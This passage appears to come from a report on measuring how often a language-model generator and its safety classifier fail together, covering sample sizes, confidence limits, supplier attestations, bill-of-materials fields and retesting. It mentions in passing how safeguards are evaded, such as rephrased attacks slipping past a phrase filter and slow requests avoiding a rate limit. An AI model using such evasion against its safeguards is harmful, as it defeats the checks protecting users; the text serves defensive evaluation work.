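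The requests that the classifier missed need the most careful grading, because only these can be joint failures. The running example has 100 of them, few enough for people to read every response twice and settle any disagreements. They should read even the 75 apparent refusals, since an automatic grader may have mistaken a harmful answer for a refusal. An automatic grader can grade the responses to the other 900 requests.

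If the integrator needs just the joint failure rate, it can run an input classifier first and send the generator only the requests the classifier missed. This saves nine-tenths of the generator's work in the example, but it doesn't give the conditional miss rate.

Step 7 checks whether the components behave in the application as they did separately, which Alotaibi and Ahmed's safeguards did not. The harmless requests should come from the integrator's own traffic and exclude any it used to choose the threshold. If the application blocks 100 of 10,000 harmless requests, the upper limit on its false alarm rate is about 1.2%. If it blocks 10 of 1,000, the limit is about 1.7%. Attackers who adapt to the application need a separate test.

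### How many requests?

An integrator who wants to show with 95% confidence that the joint failure rate is below 0.1% needs to test 2,995 requests if no joint failures occur, and more if any do. The 2,995 figure comes from the formula for tests without failures.

| Joint failures in the test | Requests needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 |
| 1 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | about 6,290 |

*CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing policies trained by reinforcement learning, has a similar table with values of 45, 77 and 105 for a limit of 5% at 90% confidence.

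A system can fail such a test even if it is much safer than the target. A system with a true joint failure rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the target, has only about a 74% chance of completing 2,995 requests without a joint failure. Adding requests until the result passes weakens the guarantee. Suppose the integrator plans to stop at 2,995 requests if there is no failure, and to continue to 4,740 if there is one, passing the system if there is no second failure. A system with a true rate of exactly 0.1% would then pass about 7.6% of the time, instead of the 5% that a 95% limit allows. The integrator should set both the number of requests and the number of failures it will tolerate before testing starts.

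Many public test sets are too small for this purpose. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the example of AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful prompts. A test with no failures on this set gives an upper limit of about 0.57% on the failure rate. It also does little to distinguish a true rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%, because a perfect result is still 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one.

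Measuring the conditional miss rate takes fewer observations, but only answered requests count. Showing that the rate is below 10% requires at least 29 answered requests, all caught by the classifier. At a jailbreak rate of 5%, it takes about 580 harmful requests on average to get 29 answers. Roughly half of samples that size will contain fewer, so an integrator that wants to be 95% sure of getting enough should plan for about 770. A safer generator makes the test longer, and at a jailbreak rate of 0.5% the average rises to 5,800 requests.

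### Multiplying two upper limits

By the chain rule, the joint failure rate is the jailbreak rate times the conditional miss rate. If the upper limits on both rates are correct, their product is an upper limit on the joint rate. By the Bonferroni correction, the product has 95% confidence if each limit has 97.5%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes the same correction for several acceptance checks on one system, where the evaluator decides in advance how to divide the allowed error among the checks.

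When the jailbreak rate and the conditional miss rate come from the same test, counting joint failures directly gives a tighter upper limit than multiplying the limits for the two rates. Suppose the generator answers 29 of 580 requests and the classifier catches all 29. The upper confidence limits are 7.1% for the jailbreak rate and 11.9% for the conditional miss rate, which multiply to about 0.85%. The direct count is zero joint failures in 580 requests, which gives an upper limit of about 0.52%.

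Multiplying the generator's failure rate by the classifier's miss rate on those failures is useful when the generator's supplier has already tested it on many requests. Suppose the supplier reports harmful answers to 500 of 10,000 requests, which gives a 97.5% upper confidence limit of about 5.5%. The integrator runs a random 250 of those 500 through its classifier, which catches them all, for a 97.5% limit of about 1.5%. The joint rate is then below about 0.08% with 95% confidence, although the integrator tested only 250 requests. The 250 have to come from the requests that this generator answered. If the integrator used harmful requests of any kind, it would be multiplying by the classifier's overall miss rate instead.

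### Switching the classifier on and off

Srivastava proposes another way to measure a safeguard, by running otherwise identical tests with and without it and comparing how often a failure leads to harm. In an invented example, 12 of 40 failures (30%) cause harm without the safeguard and 1 of 80 (1.25%) does with it, a ratio of 0.04.

Both rates could be off by chance, so instead of this ratio, R-BED uses the upper limit for the rate with the safeguard, about 6.8%, divided by the lower limit for the rate without it, about 16.6%. The result is 0.41, so the evaluator can claim only that the safeguard removes at least 59% of the harm. The comparison shows the safeguard's effect only if nothing else differs between the two tests.

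For an ordinary classifier, the paired table gets much more out of the same data. Suppose the integrator in the running example gets 50 harmful answers to 1,000 requests with the classifier off and 25 to another 1,000 with it on. The conservative ratio is about 0.98, which is barely enough to show that the classifier has any effect. The paired table gives an upper limit of 62% on the conditional miss rate, so the classifier stops at least 38% of the harmful answers. The classifier halved the number of harmful answers in both tests, but the on/off comparison also has to allow for chance differences between the two runs.

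The on/off comparison is still necessary for safeguards that change what the generator receives, such as a system prompt, because they produce no verdict to put in a table. If there are several safeguards, the integrator should also test with each one switched on alone. Maiorano did this with simple programs that imitate language-model applications. One program had only usage controls, such as a limit on requests per second, and nothing to stop it from revealing confidential data. It still passed every test for such leaks, because the limit cut off each sequence of test requests before the leak could occur. A real attacker could avoid the limit by sending the requests more slowly.

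### What suppliers could attest

Many integrators can't run the paired test, for instance because they have to choose a classifier before they can access it. Suppliers could help by attesting results that others can combine.

The most useful attestation would give results for each request on a shared test set. The generator's supplier would list how many attempts at each request produced a harmful answer, such as three of eight, and the classifier's supplier would list its score for each request. Anyone could then match the two lists by request number and fill in the table. Scores are better than verdicts because the integrator can apply its own threshold, provided the supplier also lists scores for harmless requests. Karne has released such data, with compliance labels and classifier scores for each request but without the model's answers.

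Separate lists don't work for an output classifier, which has to be tested on a particular generator's answers. Its supplier could attest a conditional miss rate for each of several named generators and versions, since the rate for one generator is only a guess for another. An integrator would multiply the conditional miss rate by that generator's jailbreak rate on the same kind of requests to get the joint failure rate.

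If suppliers won't release either of these, rates for shared strata can still lower the guaranteed limit. Any rate a supplier attests for its classifier should come with the threshold and the false alarm rate at that threshold.

The statement should also include each component's base model, although none of the formulas uses it. The integrator could then check whether a generator and a classifier were made from the same weights before pairing them. It would also help researchers find out whether a shared base model makes failures coincide more often, which they can't do from product names alone.

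### What the current formats can hold

The two main bill-of-materials standards have room for much of this.

| Content | CycloneDX 1.7 | SPDX 3.0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rate per stratum | a metric with a named slice | one dictionary entry per stratum |
| Confidence limit | lower and upper bound | in the text of the metric entry |
| Threshold | no field in the metric | a matching threshold entry |
| Conditional miss rate for a named generator | a slice that names the generator | an entry that names the generator |
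| Base model | the component's pedigree, which lists its ancestors | a relationship to the parent model |
| Results for each request | a linked file | a linked file |

In SPDX, every threshold should match an entry in the metric field, so that a reader can tell which rate it belongs to. But all of these fields are optional. nd-crane's *SPDX 3.0 AI Package*, which lists the properties of a model's entry, sets the minimum number of metrics and thresholds at zero, while the supplier, version and release time are compulsory. A supplier can therefore produce a valid file with no error rates.

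The joint failure rate is harder to record because it describes a pair of components. In CycloneDX, performance metrics are part of a model card, and according to the documentation of SBoM, a software library for the format, only a component of the type "machine-learning-model" may have a model card. The integrator's application is a different type of component, so its entry can't hold the joint rate as a performance metric. The integrator could put the rate in the classifier's entry with a slice that names the generator, but other software wouldn't recognise that the number depends on both components. A separate signed statement that identifies both by their hashes would be clearer. The in-toto format for test results could already hold the results for each request.

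### Leaked tests, secrets, cost and the number of pairs

A shared test set is useful only while suppliers don't train on it. If both do, their components will do well on its requests but may still fail together on others. Even a small change in wording can reveal this. When Maiorano had a language model rephrase the test attacks, the block rate of a filter that looked for known phrases fell by 15 percentage points for jailbreaks and 25 points for attempts to extract the system prompt. That filter had only eight patterns, so a learned classifier's block rate may fall less.

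A third party could keep the requests private, run both components on them and publish the results with a hash of the list, so that an integrator could check that two attestations refer to the same requests. The evidence would also be more independent. Srivastava grades evidence from I0, for a team that assesses its own system, to I3, for an outside party with no commercial stake in the result. A testing company that relies on the suppliers for repeat business might not qualify for I3. The requests would also become less secret with use, because the supplier of a hosted model receives every request the tester sends. The third party would have to replace some of them in each round and compare the results on old and new requests.

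Suppliers also have reasons to keep their results private. A list of harmful requests that a generator answers is a list of attacks, and a classifier's scores can help an attacker find wordings that it misses. Maiorano notes that commercial vendors of attack-simulation tools keep their detection methods closed and publish no comparable figures by category of threat. A third party could match the lists privately and publish only the four counts in the table. These are enough to calculate the joint rate, the conditional miss rate and their confidence limits, and they don't reveal which requests succeeded. However, the integrator can't then change the threshold unless the third party publishes the counts for several thresholds.

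Cost is a weaker objection for moderate limits, since 3,000 requests are few by the standards of model evaluation, but it becomes decisive for very rare harms. Kaur calculates that for harm rates below about 0.0014%, even 100,000 requests without a failure can't halve the odds that the true rate is at that level rather than half as high. For harms this rare, suppliers would need evidence other than a larger test set, such as a more targeted search for failures or, for some actions, a permission check simple enough to verify.

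Input classifiers don't have to be tested with every generator. Their scores don't depend on the generator, so each version of each product can be run once on the same requests, and any pair's joint failure rate can be calculated from the results for each request. Ten generators and ten input classifiers, each with four versions a year, make 1,600 pairs but would take only 80 runs. Output classifiers need a run for every pair, although the generators' answers can be stored and reused. Stacks whose components alter the prompt need a test of each exact combination, so their number of tests still grows with the number of combinations.

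### When to test again

An attested joint failure rate applies to one configuration, and either supplier can change its part. Srivastava proposes that each piece of evidence list the components it depends on and how critical each one is. If a critical component changes, a patch requires a review, a minor update requires a retest, and a major change invalidates the evidence. For less critical components, the response is one or two steps milder. Srivastava describes these rules as illustrative defaults and doesn't cover many patches adding up to a large change. For the joint failure rate, the generator, the classifier and the threshold are all critical.

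Stored results can make a retest much cheaper, depending on what has changed.

| Change | What the integrator must repeat |
|---|---|
| Classifier's threshold | only the counting, from the stored scores on harmful and harmless requests |
| Classifier's version | the classifier's run on the stored requests or answers, and on the harmless set |
| Generator's version, system prompt or sampling settings | the generator's run and the grading, any output classifier's run, and the harmless set |
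| Definition of a harmful answer | the grading |
| Users' requests, for example after a launch in a new language | the whole test, with new requests |

A new safeguard that rewords prompts also requires the whole test, because both components may receive different text from before.

A hosted model's version can change without notice. In Yang's study, an unrequested version of Claude Opus judged 79% of the harmful actions in one collection and 32% in another, so the effect of the switch could have been mistaken for a difference between the collections. An integrator that uses a hosted model should therefore keep logging the version after the test and treat an unexpected version as a reason to retest.

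Changing the text around a request can affect a model's results as much as changing the model's version. According to Yang's records, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the same actions in two runs that used different instructions and ways of delivering the tasks. It raised false alarms on 6 of 379 harmless actions in one run and 76 in the other. Claude Opus 4.8 missed 48 of 560 harmful actions in one run and 72 in the other.

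If the integrator or a supplier retrains the classifier on the joint failures from a test, the integrator can no longer use the same requests to measure the new joint failure rate. In the running example, the retrained classifier may catch all 25 joint failures because it has learned those 25 requests. The integrator then needs a new full-size sample of harmful requests from the same population.
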